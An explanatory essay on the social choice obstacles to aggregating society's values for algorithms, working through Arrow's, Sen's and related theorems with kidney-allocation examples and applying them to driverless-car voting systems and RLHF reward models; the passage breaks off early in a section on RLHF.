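# Social choice obstacles to aggregating societal values for algorithms

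## The proposal to build society's values into algorithms

Social choice theory studies how groups whose members disagree can turn individual votes, preferences or judgments into collective ones (List, 2013, *Social choice theory*). The field goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's work on voting in 1785, and the economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form in 1951. Since about 2016, some computer scientists have proposed applying it to machines by asking many people what an algorithm should value, combining the answers by a rule, and building the result into the algorithm.

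Whoever programs a driverless car has to decide how much risk to shift from passengers to pedestrians. Whoever writes software that matches donated kidneys to patients has to decide whether a young patient goes ahead of an old one who has waited longer. Engineering does not settle these questions, and the people affected disagree about the answers. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that this disagreement is permanent, because even someone who had found the true moral theory could not expect to persuade everyone else by evidence and reasoning. A designer who encoded that theory would therefore be imposing it on people who reject it. Gabriel asks instead for a fair way to choose the principles, and aggregating people's views is one candidate.

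There are four difficulties in aggregating society's values. Theorists have proved that no rule for combining rankings meets every desirable condition. People can gain by misreporting their preferences. They may also answer the same question differently when asked again. And some values may have no common scale for ranking them.

### Society in the loop

*Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) gave the proposal its best-known slogan. Rahwan wrote the first version as a Medium post in August 2016, while at the MIT Media Lab. He started from an older engineering idea, the human in the loop, who supervises an automated system and can step in. That person catches mistakes, as when a credit-scoring program turns down an adult because somebody mistyped the applicant's age, and is also someone others can hold responsible.

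Rahwan thinks human oversight works well where everyone wants the same thing from the system. For example, a pilot oversees an autopilot, and everyone aboard wants to land safely. Oversight works less well for software that steers millions of cars or filters the news for millions of readers, because the people affected have competing interests and an expert operator has no special authority to decide whose interest should give way. Political philosophers have long treated that as a question about the social contract, the agreement by which people consent to be governed. Rahwan therefore proposes the formula "SITL = HITL + Social Contract" (society in the loop equals human in the loop plus a social contract).

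The added term covers two agreements. A society has to agree on trade-offs between values, such as security and privacy, or between different definitions of fairness. It also has to agree on who benefits and who bears the burdens, for instance how passengers and pedestrians share the safety gains from driverless cars.

Rahwan leaves open how a society would reach those agreements. He mentions computational social choice, the branch of computer science that studies algorithms for combining preferences, and a proposal by the philosopher Derek Leben. Under Leben's proposal, a car does what rational people would choose if they did not know whether they were the passenger or the pedestrian, which Leben takes to mean making the worst outcome for anyone as mild as possible. The two routes can conflict, since a majority may well vote for an option that leaves one person very badly off, and Rahwan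 does not choose between them. He also addresses the journalist Walter Lippmann's complaint that the public knows too little to judge matters of policy. Rahwan grants much of this, but replies that experts cannot dictate what a society's values should be. His reply supports consulting the public but does not explain how to combine people's views.

### Rankings and rules for combining them

A small example shows what counting involves. Suppose a transplant authority must pick one of three policies. Under *life-years*, each kidney goes to the patient who will gain the most years of life from it. Under *longest wait*, it goes to whoever has been on the list longest. Under *lottery*, the authority draws at random among the suitable patients. Three people rank the policies:

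| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | life-years | longest wait | lottery |
| Tom | life-years | longest wait | lottery |
| Ruth | longest wait | lottery | life-years |

Each row is a preference ordering, a ranking that is complete (the person has ranked every pair of alternatives or called them tied) and transitive (someone who puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C). The whole table is a profile. An aggregation rule takes any profile and returns one collective ranking or choice. It must work for any profile because the designers fix the rule before they see the rankings. Without ties, one person can rank three policies in six ways, so even this group of three has 216 possible profiles.

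If the authority compares the policies in pairs and follows the majority, life-years wins, beating each of the others two to one. If it uses the Borda count, which gives a policy one point for every alternative a voter ranks below it, life-years and longest wait tie with 4 points each, and lottery gets 1. If it picks the policy that the fewest people put last, longest wait wins, because nobody put it last. The voters' rankings are the same in each case, but the rules give different weight to Ruth's strong objection against a bare majority. How much weight it should get is itself a moral question.

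The rankings also don't show how strong the objection is. Ruth may find life-years abhorrent because it sends older patients to the back of the queue, while Ines and Tom may hardly care. To record this difference, the authority would need cardinal utilities, which are numbers for how much each person favours each policy. It would also need some reason to think that Ruth's numbers and Tom's are on the same scale.

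### A voting system for driverless cars

Unlike a transplant authority, an algorithm must also handle cases that nobody has ranked. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) sets out the best-known complete version of the proposal, a four-step method that covers such cases.

1. **Collect choices.** The data came from the Moral Machine, a public website that shows visitors a driverless car with failed brakes and asks which of two groups it should sacrifice. The set holds 18,254,285 such choices by 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each. Twenty-two features describe each outcome: whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many there are of each of 20 character types, among them pregnant women, female doctors and dogs. The total number of characters makes a twenty-third.

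2. **Fit a model to each person.** The model gives person *i* a list of 23 weights, β*ᵢ*, one for each feature. The score of an outcome *x* is the weighted sum β*ᵢ*·*x*. People are not perfectly consistent, so the model adds random noise, and the probability that the person picks *x* over *z* is Φ(β*ᵢ*·(*x* − *z*)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 84%. The fitting procedure, maximum likelihood, finds the weights that make the person's recorded choices most probable.

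3. **Average the models.** The summary of society is the plain mean of all the weight lists, β̄ = (β₁ + … + β*ₙ*)/*n*. The reason is speed, since a car about to crash cannot poll 1.3 million models.

4. **Choose.** In a new dilemma the system computes β̄·*x* for each available outcome and picks the highest. Noothigattu and colleagues reserve this for cases where every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law gives no answer.

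A theorem justifies calling this voting. It covers any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all alternatives alike, and never penalises an alternative for moving up in somebody's ranking. When such a rule is applied to the spread of rankings that the summary model generates, the highest-scoring outcome always wins or ties. All three counts used on the kidney policies are rules of this sort. So although they gave three answers for Ines, Tom and Ruth, the choice between them appears not to matter here.

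It goes away because of step 3. The theorem is about rankings drawn from a single averaged model, in which all remaining disagreement is noise around one set of scores. In real groups, disagreements like the one between Ruth and Ines are not just noise. In effect, the averaging is the aggregation rule, and it settles any dispute before the "vote" takes place. Noothigattu and colleagues say they would have preferred a summary as close as possible to the mix of rankings across all voters, but they saw no straightforward way to compute it and averaged utilities as a stand-in.

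To test how much is lost by using the summary, they compared its choice on 3,000 test cases with the winner of a Borda count over rankings sampled from the individual models. The two agreed 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. This is decent evidence that averaging approximates a Borda count well, but not that the Borda count is the right rule. The test also assumes that the individual models are accurate.

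There is more reason to doubt the models. Nobody knows what the 1.3 million would have chosen together, so Noothigattu and colleagues could check this step only on simulated voters whose true weights they had set. With 10 features and 30 choices per voter, the fitted models produced the right collective winner in 84.3% of cases, and with 20 features, in 74.6%. Visitors to the Moral Machine made about 14 choices each, on 23 features, and many different lists of weights will fit so few answers equally well. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that 14 may be too few, and they point to later work that improved predictions by assuming that everyone's weights come from a common distribution, so that each person's answers help to estimate everyone else's. They also hope that averaging cancels out much of the error from careless or ill-informed answers. It will if the errors are random, but it would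 not remove a mistake that most visitors share.

Averaging the fitted weights also gives some people more influence than others. Larger weights make a consistent pattern of answers more probable, so the fitting gives larger weights to a person who answers by a rigid rule than to a person who wavers, and the first person pulls the mean further.

### Where the proposal stands

Seth Baum's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024) found that such systems were uncommon and mostly confined to research. But developers of language models now routinely combine people's preferences by training the models on paid annotators' choices between pairs of responses. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, describes such methods as compressing human preferences into one reward signal meant to apply to everyone. According to *AI of the People,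 by the People, for the People* (2026), this training rarely uses mechanisms from social choice theory and resolves disagreement between annotators only implicitly.

Some researchers have moved away from reducing a society's values to a single average. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents a society as several value systems and assigns each person to one of them. It assumes that people nearly agree on what the values mean but differ in how they rank outcomes by those values. This keeps Ruth distinct from Ines, but it does not yet provide a way to choose one kidney policy for both. The Advanced Research + Invention Agency, a British government funder, also supported *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), which concerns a social choice approach to collective consent, as part of a project on aggregating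 safety preferences for AI systems.

### What designers still have to decide

Much of the appeal of aggregating society's values is that it seems to spare designers from making ethical decisions themselves. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) lists their motives. Some designers think it unfair to impose their own ethics on everyone else. Some would rather not do ethics, so they leave the question to society. Others expect a crowd to judge better than an individual, though Baum points out that "better" presupposes a standard that the crowd did not supply.

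He objects to the first two motives on the grounds that society has no single aggregate view to discover. The result of any aggregation depends on three decisions that someone must make first.

*Standing* is the question of whose values count. In practice, Noothigattu and colleagues gave standing to whoever visited a website. For kidney allocation, the people with standing might include patients on the list, donors, taxpayers, and people who will need a transplant in twenty years. Baum notes that about a quarter of the world's population is under 15, and that leaving out future generations could bias the result heavily towards the present.

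*Measurement* is how the designers find out what those people value. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learns from her driving will speed, while one that follows her answers about how she ought to drive will save energy. Either result could be taken as her real view. Measured values can vary enormously. He cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses, in which the annual rates ranged from −6% to infinity.

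*Aggregation* is the rule for combining the results.

Designers cannot leave these decisions to the process itself, because a vote on who may vote already needs an electorate. Baum concludes that aggregation can at most reduce how far designers impose their views. That reduction seems worthwhile, since an authority that commits to the Borda count before seeing any rankings gives up much of its control over which kidney policy wins. If it chose the rule after seeing the table above, it could make either life-years or longest wait win.

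The four difficulties affect these decisions unequally. The impossibility theorems concern only aggregation. They apply even when standing is settled and everyone has submitted a complete, transitive ordering. Unstable preferences are a measurement problem, because a ranking that Tom would reverse next month is a poor record of what he values.

Values that resist ranking are a problem whether designers ask people for rankings or for numbers. A person who cannot say whether fairness to those who have waited matters more than years of life cannot give a complete ranking. Designers who ask for numbers instead encounter what psychologists call protected values, which people refuse to trade for any amount of something else. In Baum's example, one person holds that nobody may ever pollute excessively, and another holds that nobody may ever restrict how people drive. Both views would be measured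 as infinitely strong, but opposed, and a designer who caps them at a finite number misrepresents both people.

People misreport their preferences during measurement, but the rule gives them a reason to do so. Under the Borda count, life-years and longest wait tied at 4 points. If Ines pretends to rank the lottery above longest wait, longest wait drops to 3 and her favourite, life-years, wins outright. In a 2024 paper, Baum counts this as only one kind of manipulation among many. He finds that the other decisions can be manipulated too, since whoever controls the design can write loaded questions, draw voting districts to suit one side, or give standing only to allies.

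## Impossibility theorems about combining people's rankings

Majority rule works well for choosing between two alternatives, but difficulties begin when there is a third. As List explains, Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with two alternatives, majority rule is the only rule that accepts every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both alternatives alike, and lets one changed vote break a tie.

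### Condorcet cycles

Suppose the transplant authority consults three groups of equal size, and each group has a different favourite among the three kidney policies:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years group | life-years | longest wait | lottery |
| Longest-wait group | longest wait | lottery | life-years |
| Lottery group | lottery | life-years | longest wait |

Two of the three groups prefer life-years to longest wait, two prefer longest wait to the lottery, and two prefer the lottery to life-years. The majority's preferences therefore form a Condorcet cycle, even though every individual's ranking is transitive. Whichever policy the authority adopts, two-thirds of the people would prefer one particular alternative to it.

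The authority could hold votes between pairs of policies and drop the loser each time, but the order of the votes would then decide the result. If the first vote is between life-years and longest wait, life-years wins and then loses to the lottery. If the first vote is between longest wait and the lottery, longest wait wins and then loses to life-years. A program that switched to whatever policy a majority preferred to its current one would never stop switching. The Borda count gives a three-way tie here.

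How often real groups produce cycles is an empirical question, but a designer who fixes the rule in advance has to decide how it will handle them, even if they turn out to be rare.

### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting can produce cycles. Kenneth Arrow asked whether another rule could do better, and set five conditions that a good rule should meet.

1. *Universal domain.* The rule accepts every profile of complete and transitive rankings. Without this, designers might have to turn some people's rankings away.
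2. *Ordering.* The collective ranking is itself complete and transitive. Completeness gives the algorithm an answer for every pair of alternatives, and transitivity keeps it out of cycles. A system that scores every option and picks the highest score has an ordering of this kind built in.
3. *The weak Pareto principle*, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. If everyone strictly prefers one alternative to another, so does the collective ranking. Without this, the rule could overrule the whole society.
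4. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The collective ranking of two alternatives depends only on how each person ranks those two. People's opinions of the lottery should make no difference to whether life-years comes above longest wait. With this condition the authority can settle one question without asking about everything else.
5. *Non-dictatorship.* There is nobody whose strict preferences become the collective ones on every profile, whatever everyone else thinks.

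Arrow proved that when a finite group of two or more people ranks three or more alternatives, no rule meets all five conditions. Pairwise majority voting meets every condition except ordering. The Borda count fails independence, because when Ines moved the lottery above longest wait, life-years went from tying with longest wait to beating it, although nobody had changed how they ranked those two against each other.

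The proof takes a rule that meets the other four conditions and shows that it must have a dictator. A group is *decisive* if, whenever all its members prefer one option to another, the collective ranking places that option higher, whatever everyone else prefers. The Pareto principle makes the whole society decisive. The proof then finds smaller and smaller decisive groups until one person is left, who is the dictator.

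The first step of the proof is to show that a group that can decide one comparison alone can decide them all. Suppose the collective ranking puts life-years above longest wait whenever everyone in a group prefers life-years and everyone outside it prefers longest wait. Now suppose the members rank life-years first, longest wait second and the lottery third, while the outsiders all rank longest wait first and order the other two as they like. The collective ranking puts life-years above longest wait because the group decides that comparison, and longest wait above the lottery because everyone agrees on it. By transitivity, it puts life-years above the lottery. By independence, this result depends only on how people rank those two policies, and the outsiders could have ranked them either way. The group therefore also decides life-years over the lottery, whatever the outsiders prefer. Similar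 arguments with the policies in other positions extend this to every pair.

Now take any decisive group with at least two members and split it into two parts. Give one part the ranking of the life-years group in the table above, give the other part the ranking of the longest-wait group, and give everyone outside the ranking of the lottery group. The sizes no longer matter. Both parts prefer longest wait to the lottery, so the collective ranking does too. There are two possibilities for life-years:

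- If life-years is above the lottery in the collective ranking, the part with the life-years ranking has won alone, because everyone else prefers the lottery to life-years.
- If it is not, then longest wait, which is above the lottery, must also be above life-years. In that case the part with the longest-wait ranking has won alone, because everyone else prefers life-years to longest wait.

Either way, one part has determined the ranking of one pair by itself, so it is decisive on every pair. In any finite society, repeatedly splitting the decisive part leaves a single decisive person, who is a dictator.

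### What Arrow's theorem means for an algorithm

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023), Mishra applies the theorem to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on annotators' choices between responses. Mishra concludes that no unique voting rule lets developers train a model this way while treating every annotator equally. When majority preferences form a cycle, there is no settled answer to what the majority wants, which is a further problem beyond minorities losing votes.

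The conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports. The Borda count treats annotators equally and always returns a ranking, so developers can treat annotators equally if they give up independence. Arrow's set-up also differs from RLHF because his rule takes a full ranking from each person, while an annotator compares only some of the possible responses. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* finds that differences between the two settings prevent well-known theorems from applying immediately.

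*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* observes that current methods treat conflicting preferences as noisy observations of one underlying truth. If they were, there would be no conflict of values to resolve. Combining preferences would be an estimation problem, and Condorcet's jury theorem would be more relevant than Arrow's theorem. The jury theorem concerns a yes-or-no question with a correct answer, on which people judge independently and each is right with the same probability above one half. A majority is then more reliable than any one person, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. If each person is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. These assumptions may well suit questions about a response's factual accuracy, but they are much less plausible for Ruth's dispute with Ines, which has no agreed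 correct answer against which to measure their reliability.

Gabriel counts the impossibility theorems among the main obstacles to what he calls aggregationist alignment, in which a system continually collects and combines people's preferences as it acts. He contrasts this with a democratic approach, in which people settle on principles through voting, discussion and civic engagement. But a vote on three or more candidate principles also combines rankings, so Arrow's theorem applies to it too. Any advantage of the democratic approach must come from the discussion or from the legitimacy of the procedure.

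List notes that the theorem also applies to one person reconciling several criteria, so a designer cannot avoid it by consulting nobody. A designer who ranks the policies by years of life saved, by respect for those who have waited and by equality has three rankings to combine under the same five conditions. The "dictator" here would be a criterion that always prevails, which some designers may find acceptable.

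### Rights against unanimous preferences

Amartya Sen published a different impossibility result in 1970 that doesn't use independence. He wanted individuals to have some protected sphere. For example, if two states of the world differ only in whether I sleep on my left side or my right, my preference should settle which is better. His condition of *minimal liberalism* requires only that at least two people's preferences each settle the ranking of at least one pair of alternatives in this way.

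Sen's example has two people, Lewd and Prude, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. There are three possible outcomes: Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | nobody reads |
| Prude | nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |

Lewd would rather read the book than have nobody read it, and that choice is his business, so "Lewd reads" ranks above "nobody reads". Prude would rather have nobody read the book than read it himself, and that choice is his business, so "nobody reads" ranks above "Prude reads". But both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so by the Pareto principle "Prude reads" ranks above "Lewd reads". The three rankings form a cycle. Sen proved that no rule works for every profile of preferences, avoids cycles, respects unanimous preferences and satisfies minimal liberalism.

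Suppose a language model lets each user decide whether it tells them crude jokes. Users who care more about what others hear than about what they hear themselves can recreate Sen's example exactly. Mishra infers that a democratic form of RLHF cannot let more than one annotator build in their private ethical preferences regardless of what the others prefer. That follows only if developers insist on the Pareto principle. They could instead protect individual choices and ignore a unanimous preference that comes from wanting to control other people's private choices.

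Some cases give independent reasons to doubt the Pareto principle. List describes two men who both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his own chances. Their preference is unanimous but rests on beliefs that cannot both be true, so it is poor evidence that the duel is a good idea. Other critics reject Sen's account of rights. On a rival account, a right is a freedom to act, such as the freedom to open a book, rather than a power to fix part of society's ranking.

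Gabriel describes rights as claims that individuals hold against the collective and that resist aggregation. Sen's theorem makes this precise by showing that a designer cannot expect a rule that follows every unanimous preference to guarantee rights as well.

### Voting on reasons and voting on conclusions

People hold reasons for their preferences, and designers might ask for those instead. A court does something similar when it rules on a breach of contract. The defendant is liable if, and only if, the contract forbade the act and the defendant did it. Three judges vote:

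| | Contract forbade the act | Defendant did it | Defendant is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for liability, and a majority rejects liability. The philosopher Philip Pettit named this problem the discursive dilemma. The defendant loses if the court votes on the reasons and draws the conclusion from them, but wins if the court votes directly on the conclusion.

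List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. If an agenda contains two independent propositions and their conjunction (the claim that both are true), no rule can accept every combination of consistent and complete individual opinions, return consistent and complete collective opinions, count everyone equally, and decide each proposition by the same method from the votes on that proposition alone. The Condorcet cycle follows the same pattern. If people vote separately on "life-years is better than longest wait" and on the other two comparisons, the majority accepts a set of claims that violates transitivity.

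Software that allocates kidneys can easily run into this dilemma. Suppose everyone agrees that the software should use life-years if and only if both doctors can predict them reliably and it is fair to favour patients who would gain more. If the public's votes split as the judges' did, majorities would endorse each reason but oppose the policy.

Developers of language models use both kinds of question. In RLHF, people judge particular responses. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) discusses an alternative, constitutional AI, in which people write general principles and a model judges responses by them. The same people, with the same consistent views, could therefore produce models that behave in opposite ways, depending on which method the developers chose.

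### Using numbers instead of rankings

Sen's own response to Arrow was that rankings contain too little information. Suppose the authority obtains cardinal utilities for Ines, Tom and Ruth that record how strongly each of them feels:

| | Life-years | Longest wait | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Tom | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Ruth | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| Sum | 12 | 18 | 13 |

Longest wait wins when the numbers are added, because Ruth's strong objection to life-years outweighs the mild preferences of the other two. The sum also meets Arrow's conditions, restated for numbers. It meets independence because the comparison of two policies uses only people's numbers for those two.

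But if Ines and Tom had answered on a scale ten times as long, their numbers would be 60, 50 and 40, which carry the same information about each of them. The sums would then be 120 for life-years, 108 for longest wait and 85 for the lottery, so life-years would win. If nothing fixes the length of one person's scale relative to another's, a rule must give the same answer in both cases. Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility then returns, though it can be avoided by allowing comparisons between people.

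Different rules need different comparisons. Summing scores requires that a one-point gain or loss mean the same for Ruth as for Tom. The rule *maximin*, which ranks policies by how the worst-off person fares, requires comparable levels. On the original numbers, it picks longest wait, where the lowest score is 5. Adding 100 to all of Ruth's numbers would not change the order of the sums, but maximin would switch to life-years because Ines and Tom would now be the worst off.

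The economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for the sum in 1955. Suppose every individual, and society too, ranks gambles by expected utility, meaning that the value of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose also that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Then society's utility must have the form

*W*(*x*) = *a*₁*u*₁(*x*) + *a*₂*u*₂(*x*) + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*) + *b*,

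where *u*ᵢ(*x*) is person *i*'s utility from outcome *x*, and *aᵢ* and *b* are constants. The reason is that society's valuation of a gamble can depend only on the list of individual expected utilities. All of these, society's included, change in proportion to the probabilities, and a function that responds to the list in that way must be a weighted sum. A stronger Pareto condition, under which society prefers whatever benefits someone and harms nobody, lets the designer choose positive weights.

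The theorem does not determine the weights. Doubling Ruth's scale and halving her weight leaves *W* unchanged, so we cannot use the formula to decide how much one person should count against another. The economist Peter Diamond also challenged the premise that society should rank gambles by expected utility. If two patients have equal claims to a kidney, giving it to one of them outright scores no worse than tossing a coin under an equally weighted sum. Many people think the coin toss is fairer, which is also the main appeal of the lottery policy.

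Arrow thought that comparing utilities between people had no meaning. A designer can still put Ruth and Ines on a common scale, for instance by giving each person's favourite policy a 1 and least favourite a 0. On the numbers above, this returns life-years and longest wait to a tie at 2, because it removes the difference between Ruth's strong feelings and Ines's mild ones. It also makes each person's scale depend on which policies are included. List also raises a moral objection to such scales. If someone is satisfied only by caviar, it isn't obvious that their dissatisfaction with cheap food should count as much as another person's hunger.

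Numbers are easier to compare across people if they measure something more objective, such as resources or health. The authority could count years of healthy life for each patient without asking how anyone feels about them. But it would then be aggregating what the designers think is good for people rather than what people value.

Asking people to grade policies from A to E has a similar problem. One proposal is to use the median as the collective grade, meaning the middle grade when all are put in order. A policy's median grade doesn't depend on what people think of other policies, but it means little unless an A from a harsh grader and an A from a generous one express the same opinion.

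Researchers still work on cardinal methods. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) derives methods that maximise the sum of utilities subject to limits on the harm to any individual or group, and illustrates them with real preferences about kidney allocation, among other data. A limit on harm would rule out choices that achieve a high total despite being disastrous for one person, but it would not settle whose utility scale to use. The voting system for driverless cars also made a comparison between people when it averaged their fitted weights.

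### Whether AI systems are exempt

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, suggests that Arrow's theorem may not constrain AI systems. He attributes the theorem to two constraints: one person's preferences can't be compared with another's, and people must have no reason to misreport their preferences (incentive compatibility). He thinks an AI system may be free of both.

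Incentive compatibility is a condition of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which concerns strategic voting, and not of Arrow's theorem. It is related to Arrow's independence condition because rules that violate independence often reward misreporting. A system that never asks for votes might not need independence as a safeguard, but people who know that a system learns from their behaviour can change their behaviour.

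Eckersley's argument about incomparability is stronger. Collecting more than the rankings Arrow's rule uses, such as how much people pay, how long they hesitate or what they give up, does not produce a common scale. Muandet (2022), in *Impossibility of Collective Intelligence*, proves an Arrow-like theorem for algorithms that learn from three or more differing sources of data, such as individuals, hospitals or demographic groups. The algorithm receives a numerical error for each source, so it has more than rankings. Muandet requires that its choices stay the same when the scale of any one source is stretched or shifted. Together with versions of the Pareto principle and independence, this leaves only algorithms that learn from a single source, the counterpart of a dictator. An AI system therefore escapes Arrow's theorem if its designers supply comparisons between people, but they have to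 justify those comparisons on other grounds.

Eckersley thinks comparability leaves some problems unsolved, and cites theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Even when welfare is fully comparable, every complete ranking of such outcomes conflicts with some strong moral intuition. A ranking by total welfare, for example, puts an enormous population with lives barely worth living above a smaller, very happy one.

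### Restricting the rankings people may hold

If designers know something about the rankings in advance, they can drop the universal domain condition. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 how much this helps when a profile is *single-peaked*. This means the alternatives can be arranged in a line so that each person has a favourite position and likes the others less the further they lie from it in either direction. Tax rates are the standard example. Someone who favours 30% will probably prefer 35% to 40%, and 25% to 20%.

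Majority voting cannot cycle when voters' rankings are single-peaked. With an odd number of voters, the winner is the favourite of the median voter, the one whose favourite is in the middle when all the voters' favourites are put in order along the line. The original rankings of Ines, Tom and Ruth are single-peaked if the line runs life-years, longest wait, lottery. Their favourites, in order along the line, are life-years, life-years and longest wait, so the median favourite is life-years, which beats both alternatives by majority vote.

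If three alternatives can be placed on a line so that each person prefers those closer to their favourite, the middle one is nobody's last choice, because one of the ends is always farther from the favourite. In the Condorcet cycle, every policy is some group's last choice, so the policies cannot be placed on such a line.

Designers cannot make people's opinions fall along a single dimension, though. Kidney allocation involves benefit, desert and equal chances, and there is no obvious reason why views about all three should do so. Some theorists think that discussion helps people see an issue along a common dimension, a claim that experiments could test. If the opinions don't fit, a designer who relied on single-peakedness must either exclude some people's rankings or find another rule.

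### Dropping independence

Conitzer and colleagues conclude from decades of work after Arrow that anyone who combines rankings must weaken independence to avoid dictators, ruling cliques and individual vetoes. Most familiar voting rules for three or more alternatives do so.

A drawback of the Borda count is that opinions about one policy can change the result between two others. List gives an example with 15 voters and four alternatives in which the Borda count puts *z* above *x* by 52 points to 51. One voter then rearranges their ranking without changing the order of *x* and *z*, and *x* beats *z* by 52 to 51.

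The result can also depend on which policies are on the list. Ines, Tom and Ruth's rankings produced a tie between life-years and longest wait under the Borda count. Without the lottery, which none of them ranked first, life-years would have won by two points to one. The same problem can arise with language models, because developers usually show annotators only a small sample of the immense number of responses a model could give. Under a rule that violates independence, the choice of sample can affect which response wins.

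Violating independence also has some merit. Ruth places the lottery between longest wait and life-years, which is weak evidence that she sees a large gap between those two. The Borda count uses that evidence, which majority voting discards. For designers who have only rankings, giving up independence is probably the smallest sacrifice, provided that someone other than the interested parties draws up the list of options. Doing so does not help with Sen's paradox.

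### Accepting a partial ordering

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, give up completeness instead. They take Arrow's theorem to rule out a full ranking of society's options, but point out that people agree on many of the most important comparisons, for example that saving lives is better than not saving them. These comparisons form a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of options and leaves others unranked. They define a system as socially aligned if its choices never contradict that ordering. They see human rights as one way societies already record such agreement.

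Ines, Tom and Ruth all prefer longest wait to the lottery, so unanimity ranks those two options. It cannot choose between longest wait and life-years, and it ranks no pair of options in the Condorcet cycle. Korinek and Balwit acknowledge that an aligned system gets no guidance where society disagrees, and that larger groups will usually agree on less. In some cases of disagreement, society may be content to let companies and users decide for themselves. In others any choice will be contentious, and Korinek and Balwit leave the conflict to governance.

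They also suggest that near-universal agreement could be enough. That would fill in more of the ordering, but cycles can reappear even at high levels of support. If six equal groups rank six policies in the same circular order, each starting one place further along, five-sixths of the people support every step of a cycle, so a threshold of 80% would accept all six steps. The general result that List reports implies that, with *m* alternatives, a threshold rules out cycles only if it requires more than (*m* − 1)/*m* of the people, which means more than two-thirds for three policies and more than 90% for ten.

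Even a safe threshold can leave gaps in the ranking, because enough people may prefer A to B, and B to C, without enough of them preferring A to C. If designers want the partial ordering to be transitive and also keep universal domain, independence and respect for unanimity, then by another theorem the collective ranking must consist of whatever some fixed group of people unanimously accepts. If everyone counts equally, that group has to be the whole society, so one dissenter can block any comparison.

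Eckersley also favours partial orderings, partly because a person who cannot choose between two outcomes may be torn between objectives that do not trade off against each other. He proves that removing a cycle requires leaving at least two of its comparisons undecided. If the authority ranks life-years above longest wait and longest wait above the lottery, transitivity puts life-years above the lottery, so the authority can't leave that pair undecided without also leaving one of the other two undecided.

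The system must still act when the ordering gives no answer. Eckersley lists several possible responses, including doing nothing, asking a human, choosing at random and looking for a clearly better option, and considers none of them ideal. In kidney allocation, doing nothing wastes the organ, asking a human leaves the dispute to one person, and choosing a patient at random adopts the lottery policy, which is one of the policies in dispute.

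### Choosing between rules

Arrow's theorem covers all possible sets of individual rankings. The usual rules agree on many of these sets, so the theorems do not imply that every attempt to combine preferences fails. But no rule meets every condition on every set, so designers have to decide which condition to give up, and for some sets of rankings that decision determines the result.

Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters, here restated for the kidney policies:

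| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | life-years | longest wait | lottery |
| 4 | life-years | lottery | longest wait |
| 9 | longest wait | lottery | life-years |
| 4 | lottery | life-years | longest wait |
| 2 | lottery | longest wait | life-years |

The Borda count chooses the lottery, with 25 points against 24 for longest wait and 20 for life-years. Instant runoff eliminates the policy with the fewest first places, here the lottery, and transfers its votes, after which life-years wins by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs, which compares the policies two at a time and breaks a cycle at its narrowest majority, chooses longest wait. All three rules treat the voters equally and use the same rankings. A designer who picks one of them has to justify giving weight to second choices, to first choices or to the size of majorities, and cannot do so from the voters' rankings.

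## What is proved about systems trained on human comparisons

RLHF also relies on an aggregation rule, though few developers deliberately choose one. Developers pool the annotators' choices and fit a reward model, which gives every response a single number, *r*. They then train the language model to produce high-reward responses more often, with a penalty for moving far from the original model.

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula. It puts the probability that an annotator picks response *x* over response *y* at σ(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*t*)). Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. To find the rewards, developers minimise a loss summed over all the recorded choices:

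loss = Σ log(1 + exp(−(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)))).

A choice adds almost nothing to the loss if the model scores the chosen response much higher than the rejected one, and about 3 if it scores the chosen response three points lower. Noothigattu and colleagues used a similar method for driverless cars, but they fitted a separate model to each person before averaging the models. RLHF fits one model to everybody's choices at once, so the fitting determines how disagreements are resolved.

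### The voting rule inside RLHF

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that training a reward model on human comparisons amounts to a Borda count. The proof relies on the idealised assumptions that the developers know what share of the population prefers each response in every pair, and that the reward model can score each response independently of the others.

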